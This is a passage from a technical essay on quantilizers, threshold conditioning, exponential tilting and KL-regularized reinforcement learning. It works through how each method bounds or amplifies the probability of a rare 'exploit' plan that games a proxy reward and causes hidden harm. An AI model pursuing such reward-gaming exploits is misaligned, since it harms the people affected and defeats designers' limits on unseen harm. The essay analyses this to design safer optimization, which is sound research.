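Without luck, the chance of success after one action is also the chance before the next, so when these factors are multiplied, each numerator cancels the following denominator. If two actions raise the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.4 and then to 1, the factors are 4 and 2.5, and their product is 10, which is 1/q for the whole sequence. Quantilizing each step separately is much worse, because the factor can grow to (1/q)ᵀ over T steps. There is no luck when a language model writes a text alone, one piece at a time, and the score depends only on the finished text.

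The cancellation fails when chance events change the probability of success. Suppose success has probability 0.1 at the start, and then a fair coin toss changes it to 0.199 or 0.001. After the unlucky toss, only one action leads to success, and it has probability 0.001 under the base distribution. An agent that conditions again at this point always takes that action, making it 1,000 times more likely. This exceeds the cap of 10 that held at the start, because the toss made success 100 times less likely and the agent compensated by conditioning again.

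The expected harm grows by the same factor. The base distribution produces the rare action in 0.05% of episodes, and the agent takes it in 50%. If the action does 1,000 units of hidden harm, the expected harm rises from 0.5 to 500 units. With an increase of only a factor of 10, it would have risen to 5.

The cap would hold if the agent chose a complete plan in advance. The agent would draw a plan covering both results of the toss and weight it by its overall chance of success. A plan that includes the rare action succeeds about 60% of the time, compared with 10% for plans in general, so its probability rises only six-fold. But the agent would have to evaluate whole plans, including responses to events that may never occur.

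Later work has moved further from this limit to get higher returns. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) address the problem that return-conditioned policies cannot combine the best parts of different trajectories. In their example, three recorded trajectories have returns of 80, 81 and 75, and an ordinary return-conditioned policy can at best repeat the one worth 81. Their method conditions at every step on the best return recorded from the current state, so it can combine parts of these trajectories into a better one. They proved that it does at least as well as policies whose targets must stay consistent along a trajectory.

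But when the target changes at every step, the factors no longer cancel, even when luck plays no part in the outcome, so the density ratio of the whole sequence can exceed the reciprocal of any single target's probability. The method also does not protect against gambles. In the choice between A and B, the best recorded return is 10, and conditioning on it selects B.

### Imitating past successes repeatedly

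Conditioning can also compound across rounds of training. In outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning, an agent attempts many tasks, a program labels each action with the outcomes that followed, and a network learns to imitate the actions that led to each outcome. The agent can then use the network to gather new data and repeat the process.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, split each round into two steps:

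1. Averaging mixes the policies for all the tasks into one, according to how often the agent was attempting each task in a given state.
2. Reweighting multiplies each action's probability in the mixture by its chance of producing the desired outcome, as Bayes' rule requires.

Reweighting never lowers the chance of the outcome compared with the mixture. This holds in the gamble, where conditioning raises the chance of a payoff of at least 8 from 5% to 10%, even though it sharply lowers the mean payoff. However, averaging can undo progress the agent had already made on a task. In an example with two tasks, one round made the policies about 13% worse, and in some problems the results get worse with every round.

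To remove the averaging, the correction trains a second network to learn the average policy. The agent then multiplies its previous policy for the task by the ratio of the new conditioned policy to the average one. The median improvement was only 3% on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks. When Eysenbach and colleagues made the data less balanced, it was 149% with skewed actions and 62% with skewed goals.

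The correction has a drawback for a quantilizer, because each round reweights the previous policy instead of the original base distribution, so the density ratios multiply. In the earlier example, the good action has a base probability of 1%. One round of conditioning raises it to 50%, and a second raises it to 99%. The density ratio is then 99, nearly twice the original cap of 50.5. Further rounds approach a maximizer, which suits Eysenbach and colleagues because they aim for the highest reward, not a limit on unseen harm.

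### Sampling the conditional distribution

The simplest way to sample is rejection, which draws outputs from the base distribution until one passes. This gives exactly the conditional distribution and takes 1/q draws on average, or 100 for τ = 4 in the table and 10,000 for τ = 5. Limiting the number of draws adds a safeguard, because if the agent does nothing after N failures, no output's density ratio can exceed N, whatever the threshold. With τ = 5 and N = 100, the agent writes the exploit about 1% of the time, and the expected cost is about 10 instead of 1,000.

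Giving the model the outcome as an input avoids the repeated draws. *RvS* (2021) puts such methods in one framework, where the extra input is either a goal to reach or the average reward over the coming steps. The network learns from ordinary prediction, and a user can change the target without retraining. But rare successes are still a problem, because they have to appear in the training data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a deterministic task with H steps in which any useful target requires on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded trajectories, or ten billion for 20 steps. If a user asks for a return that isn't in the data, Bayes' rule leaves the conditional distribution undefined and the network extrapolates, so the 1/q cap does not apply.

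A third approach starts with an easy threshold and raises it. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, developed it for designing proteins. They had a learned predictor of a protein's properties, which serves as the proxy reward, and a generative model of known sequences, which serves as the base distribution. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

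1. Draw sequences from a search model, which starts as a copy of the base distribution.
2. Set the threshold at a chosen percentile of their predicted scores.
3. Weight each sequence by its chance of passing, multiplied by its base probability and divided by its probability under the search model.
4. Retrain the search model on the weighted sequences.

The division in step 3 prevents the compounding that occurs in repeated imitation. The target is still the original base distribution, conditioned on an outcome above the current threshold, however far the search model has moved.

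Brookes and colleagues tested their method on a simulated search for brighter fluorescent proteins. They fitted a model to measured data and treated its output as the true brightness. They then trained the predictors and the base distribution on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest 20%, so the search had to go beyond the training data to find a bright protein. They compared their method with seven others, using three kinds of predictor, three runs for each and a budget of 10,000 sequences per run. Their method reached the highest true brightness. Three methods without a base distribution drifted into regions where the predictors wrongly indicated high brightness. The evidence favours anchoring the search to a base distribution, although there were few runs and the true brightness was a model's estimate.

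The predictor's uncertainty enters the formula in the same way as luck. Suppose it gives one sequence a score of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and another a score of 3 with a standard deviation of 4. If errors are normally distributed, their chances of reaching 8 are about 0.1% and 11%, so conditioning favours the second by a factor of nearly 80, despite its lower expected score. A high threshold can thus favour the sequences whose scores are most uncertain, and the only limit on this effect is their probability under the base distribution.

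In *Variational Search Distributions*, Steinberg, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) approximate the same conditional distribution differently, by training a search model to maximize the expected logarithm of the chance of passing, minus the KL divergence from the base distribution. The distribution that maximizes this objective is the conditional distribution given by Bayes' rule. Their method also tests its proposals and updates the predictor after each round, whereas Brookes and colleagues worked from a fixed dataset. Under certain assumptions about the predictor, the KL divergence between the estimated and true conditional distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds.

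They used a fixed τ to find many sequences above a given standard and a rising τ to find the single best one. In most experiments, each method had ten rounds of 128 proposals. With a fixed τ, their method came first on most measures across three sets of DNA and protein data. With a rising τ, it outperformed adaptive sampling on a family of artificial test functions and was competitive with a recent method based on diffusion models.

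A rival method without the KL term did badly in every fixed-τ test because its search model collapsed onto a single sequence. The base distribution in those tests was uniform, so the KL term kept the proposals varied but could not favour realistic sequences over unrealistic ones. An approximate search model also lacks the exact 1/q cap, since the density ratio can be large on a rare output even when the average error is small.

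## Exponential reweighting and KL-regularized reinforcement learning

Exponential tilting reweights each x by the factor exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the proxy reward and β is a positive number, so it uses the whole score rather than only whether the score passes a threshold. KL-regularized reinforcement learning trains a policy toward the same distribution, and engineers often use it to fine-tune language models.

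### Deriving the optimum

Training tries to maximize the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base distribution:

J(π) = Σₓ π(x) r(x) − β Σₓ π(x) ln[π(x)/π₀(x)]

The best policy follows in four steps.

1. Write r(x) as β ln exp(r(x)/β) and combine the two sums: J(π) = −β Σₓ π(x) ln[π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))].
2. The product π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) does not add up to 1 over all outputs. Call its total Z, and divide by Z to get a probability distribution, π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z.
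3. Replace the product in step 1 with Z · π*(x). This gives J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).
4. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. J therefore reaches its maximum, β ln Z, at π = π* and nowhere else.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) adds the condition that the reward has an upper limit, which keeps Z finite. Without a limit, rare outputs with very large rewards can make Z infinite, and then J has no maximum.

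With β = 1, the four-plan table gives:

| Plan | Base probability | exp(reward) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.209 |
| Good | 0.09 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.154 |
| Excellent | 0.0099 | 54.6 | 0.541 | 0.125 |
| Exploit | 0.0001 | 22,026 | 2.203 | 0.511 |

The products add up to Z ≈ 4.31. The tilted policy has a mean reward of about 5.92 and a KL divergence from the base distribution of about 4.46 nats, so its J is about 1.46, which equals ln Z. The base distribution has a J of 0.22. A policy that always writes the exploit has a J of 10 − 9.21 = 0.79. This is 0.67 less than the tilted policy's J, and the difference equals the exploit policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy, as step 3 requires.

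The derivation also works backwards, from a target distribution to a reward whose KL-regularized optimum is that target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) chooses a reward this way to correct the base distribution's errors. For any target p that gives no probability to outputs the base distribution π₀ never produces, the reward β ln[p(x)/π₀(x)] has p as its optimum. Almost any behaviour is therefore the tilted optimum for some reward, so the exponential form alone guarantees very little about what a policy does.

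### What β controls

Dividing the tilted probabilities of two outputs cancels Z:

π*(x)/π*(y) = [π₀(x)/π₀(y)] · exp([r(x) − r(y)]/β)

The reweighted distribution depends only on differences in reward divided by β. Adding 100 to every reward leaves it unchanged, and so does doubling both the rewards and β. A reported value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

When β is very large, every factor exp(r/β) is close to 1 and the policy stays close to the base distribution. As β approaches 0, all the probability moves to the outputs with the highest reward, divided in proportion to their base probabilities. In the table, most of the change happens over a narrow range of β.

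| β | Probability of the exploit | Mean proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.34 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 5.92 | 4.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 10.0 | 9.20 |

Halving β squares the factor exp(r/β). Lowering β from 2 to 1 raises the exploit's factor from 148 to 22,026 and multiplies its probability by more than 40. A designer who tuned β on the first three kinds of plan would not see this effect.

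### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the base distribution as a prior and exp(r(x)/β) as evidence, which makes the tilted optimum a posterior. Taking β as 1, the paper defines a yes-or-no event O that has probability exp(r(x)) given output x. A probability cannot exceed 1, so rewards must be zero or less. Subtracting the largest reward from every reward ensures this and leaves the tilted distribution unchanged.

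In the running example, the exploit then has a reward of 0 and always produces O. An excellent plan produces O with probability e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025, and an ordinary plan with probability e⁻¹⁰. Bayes' rule gives the tilted distribution in the table. Exponential tilting is therefore also a form of conditioning, but on a noisy test that gets harder to pass as the reward falls. Halving β is equivalent to requiring an output to pass the test twice. At β = 1, only about one in 5,100 draws from the base distribution passes, so rejection sampling would be slow even for this small example.

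For any policy, the objective J, which is the mean reward minus the KL divergence, is at most ln P(O), and the gap is the policy's KL divergence from the posterior. Training a policy to raise J therefore amounts to variational inference, which means approximating a posterior with the closest available distribution.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley use this to explain why the KL penalty belongs in the objective. A policy that maximizes reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect and the search for good texts is complete. With the penalty, the target is a distribution over texts instead of a single text. They also distinguish two kinds of failure, choosing the wrong target and approximating the right one badly. They point out that Generative Distributional Control gets comparable results by minimizing a different divergence, and that this is not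 equivalent to reinforcement learning. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), extends the argument and shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a special case of matching a target distribution.

But nobody observes O. The designer stipulates that its probability is the exponential of the reward, a choice that Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, admits may seem "peculiar and arbitrary." Describing the reward as evidence does not make it more accurate, and Bayes' rule does not determine β.

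Korbak and his co-authors also left unexplained the observation that the expected reward of language models rose during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Exact tilting produces this relationship if rewards under the base distribution are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The mean reward then rises by σ²/β and the KL divergence is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). This is at most part of the explanation, because it compares exact optima at different values of β, while the observation concerns a policy that was still learning.

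Levine reviews an older counterpart of the Bayesian reading from control theory, called control as inference. Each step of a trajectory is labeled optimal with probability exp(reward). Conditioning on every step being optimal multiplies each trajectory's probability by the exponential of its total reward. If the agent's actions fully determine what happens next, this is the same as reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness, which is KL regularization with a uniform base distribution.

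### Pass/fail rewards and threshold conditioning

Suppose the reward is 1 for outputs that score at least τ and 0 for all others, and the base distribution passes with probability q. The normalizer is then Z = 1 − q + q·exp(1/β), and the tilted policy passes with probability

μ = q·exp(1/β) / (1 − q + q·exp(1/β))

As β approaches 0, μ approaches 1. The probability of each passing output x approaches π₀(x)/q, and the probability of each failing output approaches 0. This limit is threshold conditioning, and the KL divergence approaches threshold conditioning's value of ln(1/q).

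With τ = 4 in the running example, q is 0.01. The policy passes 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. The exploit always accounts for one in a hundred passing plans, because it has the same pass/fail reward as the excellent plans and they all keep their original proportions. A small β is therefore much less dangerous here than with the graded reward, where the exploit had almost all of the probability at β = 0.5.

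Dymetman recommends choosing the pass rate μ and calculating β from it. To pass 90% of the time, a policy needs β ≈ 0.15 if its base distribution passes 1% of the time, β ≈ 0.23 if it passes 10% of the time, and β ≈ 0.45 if it passes half the time. Using the same β for models with different base pass rates therefore sets a different target pass rate for each.

Letting β approach 0 also differs from setting β to exactly 0, which removes the KL term. Without that term, every policy that always passes has the maximum reward of 1, whether it produces one answer or thousands. Threshold conditioning is only one of these policies, so the result depends on the training algorithm. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified model of this training, with an independent adjustable score for each kind of answer. In this model, if one kind of correct answer starts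 out more common than every other, it ends up with all the probability.

In the running example, that would be the excellent plan, and the exploit would disappear. If the exploit had initially been more common than the excellent plan, the model would have written only the exploit. Threshold conditioning would have kept both in their original proportions.

### When the agent does not control the luck

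The derivation assumes that the policy can choose any distribution over x. This holds, at least in principle, for a language model writing a text alone, because it picks every word. The assumption fails for an agent whose actions have uncertain results, because x then includes events the agent does not control.

The earlier choice between A, which always pays 5, and B, which loses 10 with probability 0.9 and wins 10 with probability 0.1, shows the difference at β = 1. Tilting whole trajectories gives A a weight of 0.5·e⁵ ≈ 74 and B a weight of 0.5·(0.1·e¹⁰ + 0.9·e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 1,101, almost all of it from the winning outcome. The tilted distribution therefore picks B about 94% of the time, and B nearly always wins. But when an agent picks B that often, B still wins only 10% of the time, so the agent's average reward is about −7.2.

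KL-regularized reinforcement learning behaves quite differently. The odds of winning are the same under the trained and base policies, so they cancel in the density ratio and only the choice of action contributes to the KL divergence. The optimum weights each action by the exponential of its mean reward:

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(E[r | a]/β)

The means are 5 and −8, so the agent picks B about once in 440,000 choices. The identity J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*) still holds for trajectories, but no policy can match π*, and the closest achievable policy almost always takes A.

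Levine traces the problem to how value passes backwards from later steps to earlier ones. Exact inference values an uncertain result at the logarithm of the average of exp(value), so one very good outcome can outweigh many likely, terrible ones. Variational inference removes this optimism by keeping the probabilities of chance events fixed. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012), in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, also find that applying Bayesian inference directly gives risk-sensitive control, which depends on the spread of outcomes as well as their average.

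### When the model cannot represent the optimum

A neural network can represent only some distributions, and the tilted optimum may not be among them. Step 3 of the derivation still applies, so perfect training would find the representable policy with the smallest KL(π‖π*). That policy can be very different from π*.

Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. Of the 27 possible sequences, 9 pass, and samples from the base distribution pass about 35% of the time. In the trained model, each symbol depends only on the one before it, so the third can't depend directly on the first. The model can still pass reliably by repeating one symbol. At β = 0.2, 97% of its samples were 000, 111 or 222, and at β = 0.1, 97% were 000.

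The KL penalty applied throughout, but its effect is weak here because a gain in the pass rate raises J whenever it exceeds β times the extra divergence. When β is small, even a slight gain outweighs a large loss of variety. The same model could represent policies much closer to threshold conditioning. Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The trained policy was about 0.67 from threshold conditioning, while the best policy found was about 0.37 from it.

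Minimizing the KL divergence in the other direction, from the threshold-conditioned distribution to the model, kept the model's probability spread over the passing sequences, but only about 39% of its samples passed.

Large language models can look back over a whole text, so they do not have this limitation. But Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple filters, no model writing one symbol at a time can match the conditioned distribution. Dymetman calls the link to collapse in practice a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

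Even a sufficiently flexible model may not reach the optimum. When Dymetman let the model condition on both earlier symbols, it could represent the threshold-conditioned distribution exactly. Training still collapsed at small β, even though the program computed gradients exactly rather than estimating them from samples. The optimum was unique and the model could represent it, so the failure came from the path that training took.

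### Why trained models lose variety

Researchers have looked for these failures mainly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program marks each answer right or wrong. They often measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that RLVR frequently lowers pass@k even as it raises pass@1, and that models lose skills they had before. Dymetman cites several studies in which pass@k fell below the base model's at large k.

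The explanations differ on whether the target or the training is at fault. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the target. They identify two causes:

- Small differences in reward become huge differences in probability. At β = 0.001, an answer that scores 0.01 higher than another becomes 22,000 times more likely relative to it.
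- Answers with equal rewards keep their base proportions at every β. If the base model writes one correct solution a thousand times as often as another, so does the optimum.

The second cause explains why training does not bring out rare solutions, but it cannot explain why pass@k would fall below the base model's. At the exact optimum for a pass/fail reward, the success rate μ is at least the base model's rate q for every prompt, so pass@k is at least as high as the base model's for every k. A fall on the training prompts is therefore evidence that the trained model is not at the tilted optimum. A fall on new prompts could also reflect how the model generalizes, which the derivation does not cover.

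*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) blames the direction of the divergence instead. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), penalizes a policy heavily for producing answers that the target rarely produces, but only lightly for omitting some of the answers that the target often produces. A policy can therefore score fairly well by concentrating on one group of good answers. The same property may also be useful, since *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that it lets a model learn a new task without disturbing its existing knowledge.

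If the policy can reach the target π*, both directions of the divergence have the same minimum, so the direction matters only when the policy falls short. This divergence is easily confused with the penalty KL(π‖π₀), but reversing the penalty changes the target itself. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the new target is not necessarily more varied.

A third account, from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attributes collapse to a learning dynamic in which training weights outcomes by how often they occur. A common correct answer appears in more samples, so training reinforces it more often, which makes it more common still. The proposed correction divides the learning signal for each outcome by that outcome's probability. This account agrees with the winner-take-all result for training without a KL term.

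A KL-regularized policy can collapse for practical purposes even when every action keeps a positive probability, because that probability can be extremely small. In the running example at β = 0.5, ordinary plans fall from 90% of outputs to about one in 54,000. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that if the base distribution gives every action a positive probability, so does the KL-regularized optimum. It concludes that the policy cannot collapse, but the proof doesn't rule out probabilities this small.

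GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy raises the rewards of good but rare answers so that the optimal policy gives all good answers equal probability. In their experiments with language models and models that design molecules, this increased variety without reducing quality. The remedy also gives up some of the anchoring. If every plan scoring at least 4 counted as good, the exploit would be as probable as the excellent plan, and 50 times as probable as it is under threshold conditioning.

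### Whether RLVR only reweights the base model

Dymetman takes the fall in pass@k to suggest that RLVR mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model already had. In a strict sense, this is almost unavoidable, because a language model usually gives every possible text some positive probability, and any later model is therefore a reweighting of it. The size of the reweighting factors is what matters when comparing the two models.

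With a pass/fail reward, the exact optimum can multiply a correct answer's probability by almost 1/q, where q is the base model's probability of answering correctly. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the tilted model can solve it nearly every time. A user who tried the base model a hundred times, or a researcher who measured its pass@100, would reasonably call this a new ability.

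In practice, training is limited to learning from the answers it samples. If the base model succeeds once in a trillion attempts, the samples will almost certainly contain no success to reinforce. This limit can change during training, because training on easier problems changes the policy that generates later samples. The pass@k results are therefore good evidence that the tested models lost variety, but they do not set an upper limit on what longer training can achieve.

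### KL terms in current training

Some practitioners keep the KL term and others drop it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, call KL regularization "ubiquitous" in training language models to reason. Dymetman describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, as the dominant algorithm, and GRPO's objective includes a KL penalty. He also cites two 2025 papers that recommend dropping the penalty because it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. These descriptions do not establish what share of current recipes omit the term.

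*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a reason for the disagreement. In its analysis of path-finding tasks, the variety of the model's outputs declined continuously without a KL penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some variety but reduced accuracy on the training data. The penalty helped a capable base model but could hold back a weak one.

Recipes that keep the term may still not optimize J exactly. They estimate the divergence from sampled text, commonly with one of two formulas:

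- k1 is the logarithm of the density ratio, ln[π(x)/π₀(x)]. It is negative for any text that the policy writes less often than the base model does.
- k3 is k1 plus π₀(x)/π(x) − 1. The added part averages zero over the policy's own outputs, and k3 is never negative.

Both k1 and k3 give the right KL divergence on average when the samples come from the current policy, but training on them does not necessarily push the policy in the right direction. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses the divergence over the rest of a text to decide how much credit each word fragment should get. Because k3 is never negative, it always adds to the penalty, even for fragments that should get relative credit. k1 worked better on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues address the related case where the samples come from an older version of the policy and each variant needs its own weighting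 to give the exact gradient.

### Sampling the tilted distribution directly

An engineer can also aim at the tilted distribution without training the policy at all. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, do this for agents built on proprietary models, whose internal parameters outside researchers cannot change. A smaller model first learns from the agent's past runs to predict how much reward will follow from a given situation. The algorithm then has four steps:

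1. Run N copies of the unmodified agent in parallel.
2. At chosen points, weight each partial run by an estimate of how much more likely it is under the tilted distribution than under the base distribution.
3. Draw a new set of N partial runs according to these weights, so that promising runs multiply and poor ones disappear.
4. Continue to the end and select a finished run.

With exact predictions, the weighted runs would converge to the tilted distribution as the number of runs N grows. Hwang and colleagues used 15 runs and trained the predictor on average future reward, which is simpler than the theoretical target, the logarithm of an average exponential.

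The method treats chance events as part of the policy, so it targets the distribution that picks B in the gamble. This is reasonable for a task that the agent can repeat, such as a simulated experiment, because the algorithm returns the lucky run itself and discards the others. This justification doesn't apply when the agent gets only one attempt, because the algorithm can't discard an unlucky result and use another run.

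The experiments covered online shopping, simulated science tasks and a crafting game. In the crafting game, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, the method scored 0.85, while taking the best of 15 independent runs scored 0.73. With the stronger GPT-5.1, the method scored 0.79 and best-of-15 scored 0.89. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's short, confident runs gave the predictor too little variety to learn from, so the algorithm sometimes discarded good runs. On the science tasks, the method overtook a GRPO-trained version of the same 3-billion-parameter model when it used 25 runs.

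All the main scores are for the highest-reward run in each set, not for a random draw from the tilted distribution. They show that the method is useful for search, but not how closely its samples match π*. Selecting the best run also weakens β's influence on the result, because the top-scoring run is chosen however mild the tilt. The number of runs still limits how far the result can depart from the base distribution. With 15 runs and one round of resampling, no finished run can be more than 15², or 225, times as likely as under the unmodified agent.

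## How far the three methods are the same kind of bounded optimization

If the base distribution is trusted and the score is a fixed function of the output, threshold conditioning is a form of quantilization, and KL-regularized reinforcement learning at its optimum is exponential tilting. We therefore only need to compare a quantilizer with a tilt.

There is a good mathematical case for describing the KL penalty as a more elegant form of quantilization, as researchers sometimes do. But the case does not hold for rare, high-scoring outputs, which are the reason the quantilizer's guarantee is useful.

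### Maximizing reward under a limit on divergence

A quantilizer has the highest expected reward of any policy whose max divergence from the base distribution is at most ln(1/q). Exponential tilting has the same property for KL divergence. Let π* be the tilted policy for some β, and let K be its KL divergence from the base distribution. The derivation of the tilt implies that every policy π satisfies

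E_π[r] = β ln Z + β KL(π‖π₀) − β KL(π‖π*)

The last term can only lower the reward, so if KL(π‖π₀) is at most K, the expected reward of π is at most β ln Z + βK, which is the expected reward of π*. A designer who limits the KL divergence instead of choosing β gets the same family of policies.

A quantilizer's expected reward is the average over the top fraction q of outcomes. In financial mathematics, the same average for losses is called the conditional value-at-risk. *Entropic Value‐at‐Risk* introduced a second measure, which is closely related to KL divergence and corresponds to the expected reward of a tilt, and showed that it is an upper bound on the conditional value-at-risk. A tilt with the same KL divergence as a quantilizer therefore always earns at least as much proxy reward.

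### A tilt as a quantilizer with a random q

The three methods are related by more than similar definitions, because any method whose density ratio depends only on the reward, and never falls as the reward rises, is a random mixture of quantilizers. The derivation for quantilizers below is original, though the same identity appears in risk theory.

Sort the outputs into groups by reward, from lowest to highest. Let wᵢ be the density ratio that the method gives to group i, and let qᵢ be the base probability of group i and everything above it. The density ratio of group j is the sum of the increases up to that point:

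wⱼ = w₁ + (w₂ − w₁) + … + (wⱼ − wⱼ₋₁)

A quantilizer with q = qᵢ gives a density ratio of 1/qᵢ to group i and everything above it, and zero to everything below. Running that quantilizer with probability

λᵢ = qᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ₋₁), where w₀ = 0,

therefore contributes exactly the increase wᵢ − wᵢ₋₁. None of the λᵢ are negative, because the density ratios never fall. They add up to 1, because their sum is the total probability that the method gives to all outputs.

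For the four-plan table with β = 1, the mixture is as follows.

| q | Lowest plan kept | Density ratio of that plan | Increase | Probability of using this q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | Good | 1.72 | 1.48 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | Excellent | 12.7 | 11.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.0001 | Exploit | 5,113 | 5,100 | 0.51 |

An observer could not tell the tilted policy from an agent that picks q at random with these probabilities and then quantilizes. But this agent uses q = 0.0001 and writes the exploit just over half the time.

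The mixture also has a cost guarantee, set by its largest density ratio. Every quantilizer in the mixture keeps the top group and gives it a density ratio of 1/q, so the mixture's largest density ratio is the average of 1/q. Here that is 5,113, compared with 100 for a plain 0.01-quantilizer. The safety of a tilt therefore depends on how often its mixture uses a very small q, which β controls only indirectly.

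The identity also accounts for some cases that came up earlier:

- **Ties.** The quantilizer with q = 0.05, whose cutoff falls among the good plans, is a mixture that uses q = 0.1 eight times in nine and q = 0.01 once in nine. Threshold conditioning supplies both parts.
- **Best-of-n sampling.** If there are no ties, look at the runner-up among the n draws. Given its score, the winner is a random draw from the part of the base distribution above that score. Best-of-n is therefore a quantilizer with a random q, equal to the base probability of beating the runner-up. This q averages 2/(n + 1), and the average of 1/q is n.
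- **Pass/fail rewards.** The mixture contains only the base distribution and threshold conditioning. With τ = 4 and β = 0.2, the tilted policy draws from the base distribution 40% of the time and from the passing plans 60% of the time.

The pass/fail case is the best evidence for treating the methods as the same. Every output's density ratio is at most 1/q for every value of β, so the exact optimum has the quantilizer's guarantee. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has this optimum when it includes a KL penalty, although trained models often don't reach it.

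In risk theory, the corresponding objects are spectral risk measures, which average the possible losses with weights that never fall as the losses get worse. *Spectral Risk Measures, With Adaptions For Stochastic Optimization* (2012) gives formulas for converting between such weights and mixtures of tail averages. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (2024) states that each spectral risk measure corresponds to exactly one such mixture. Replacing losses with rewards, and tail averages with quantilizers, gives the identity above.

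### The Gibbs conditioning principle

Exponential tilting also arises from threshold conditioning when the threshold applies to a batch of outputs instead of a single one. Suppose a model draws n plans independently, and we keep the batch only if its average reward reaches some high value. As n grows, the distribution of any one plan in the batches we keep approaches an exponential tilt of the base distribution. Probability theorists call this the Gibbs conditioning principle. Cattiaux and Gozlan use the name for a family of such theorems in *Deviations Lower Bounds and Conditional Principles*.

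Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, prove a version in which the average must equal a value α exactly. For a uniform distribution over finitely many values, the proof has three steps:

1. Suppose α is already the mean of the distribution. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that the first member equals j by P(the other n − 1 members total nα − j)/P(all n members total nα). This ratio approaches 1 for every j, because neighbouring totals near the expected one are almost equally likely. The condition therefore has no effect in the limit.
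2. Now tilt every member by exp(λr). This multiplies the probability of a batch by a factor that depends only on its total reward. All batches with the same total keep their relative probabilities, so conditioning on the total gives the same result before and after the tilt.
3. Choose λ so that the tilted distribution has mean α. By the first step, conditioning has no effect on the tilted distribution in the limit, so the tilted distribution is the answer.

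The parameter λ is 1/β. If the members have a standard normal distribution, the result is nearly exact even for moderate n. Given an average of α, each member is normal with mean α and variance 1 − 1/n. The tilt by exp(αx) is also normal with mean α, but its variance is 1.

*Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning* (Csiszar, Cover and Choi, 1987) also gives a version for thresholds, where the average must be at least some value above the original mean. Any fixed number of members then become independent draws from a single distribution, which has the smallest KL divergence from the original among those whose mean is at least the threshold. Under mild conditions, that distribution is the exponential tilt whose mean equals the threshold. The principle requires such a tilt to exist, which it may not if extreme rewards are too common.

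This links the methods, but applying the threshold to a batch is much more dangerous than applying it to each plan. The following calculation uses a threshold of 4 throughout.

| Condition | Exploit's share of the plans | Expected cost per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Each plan scores at least 4 | 1% | 10 |
| Two plans average at least 4 | 34% | 336 |
| A very large batch averages at least 4 | 30% | 303 |

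The exploit is common in the batches because it raises the average with the least improbability per unit of reward. It adds 10 units and has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, or 0.92 nats per unit. An excellent plan adds 4 units at 1.15 nats per unit. The exploit's advantage disappears when every plan must pass separately, because an exploit then cannot make up for an ordinary plan elsewhere in the batch.

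The quantilizer's guarantee still applies to the batch as a whole, but 1/q grows roughly as exp(2.64n). For 100 plans, 1/q is around 10¹¹⁴, which is too large to be a useful limit on harm.

### Long outputs made of many parts

The parts of one long text can play the same role as the plans in a batch. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) studies best-of-N sampling in a setting where the symbols of a sequence are independent under the KL-constrained optimum. When N grows exponentially with sequence length, the distribution of the best sample becomes close to that optimum. In an example with three symbols, the average behaviour of the two was already very close at modest lengths. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the KL divergence per symbol between the two distributions still vanishes when each symbol depends on earlier ones and the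 reward splits into local terms.

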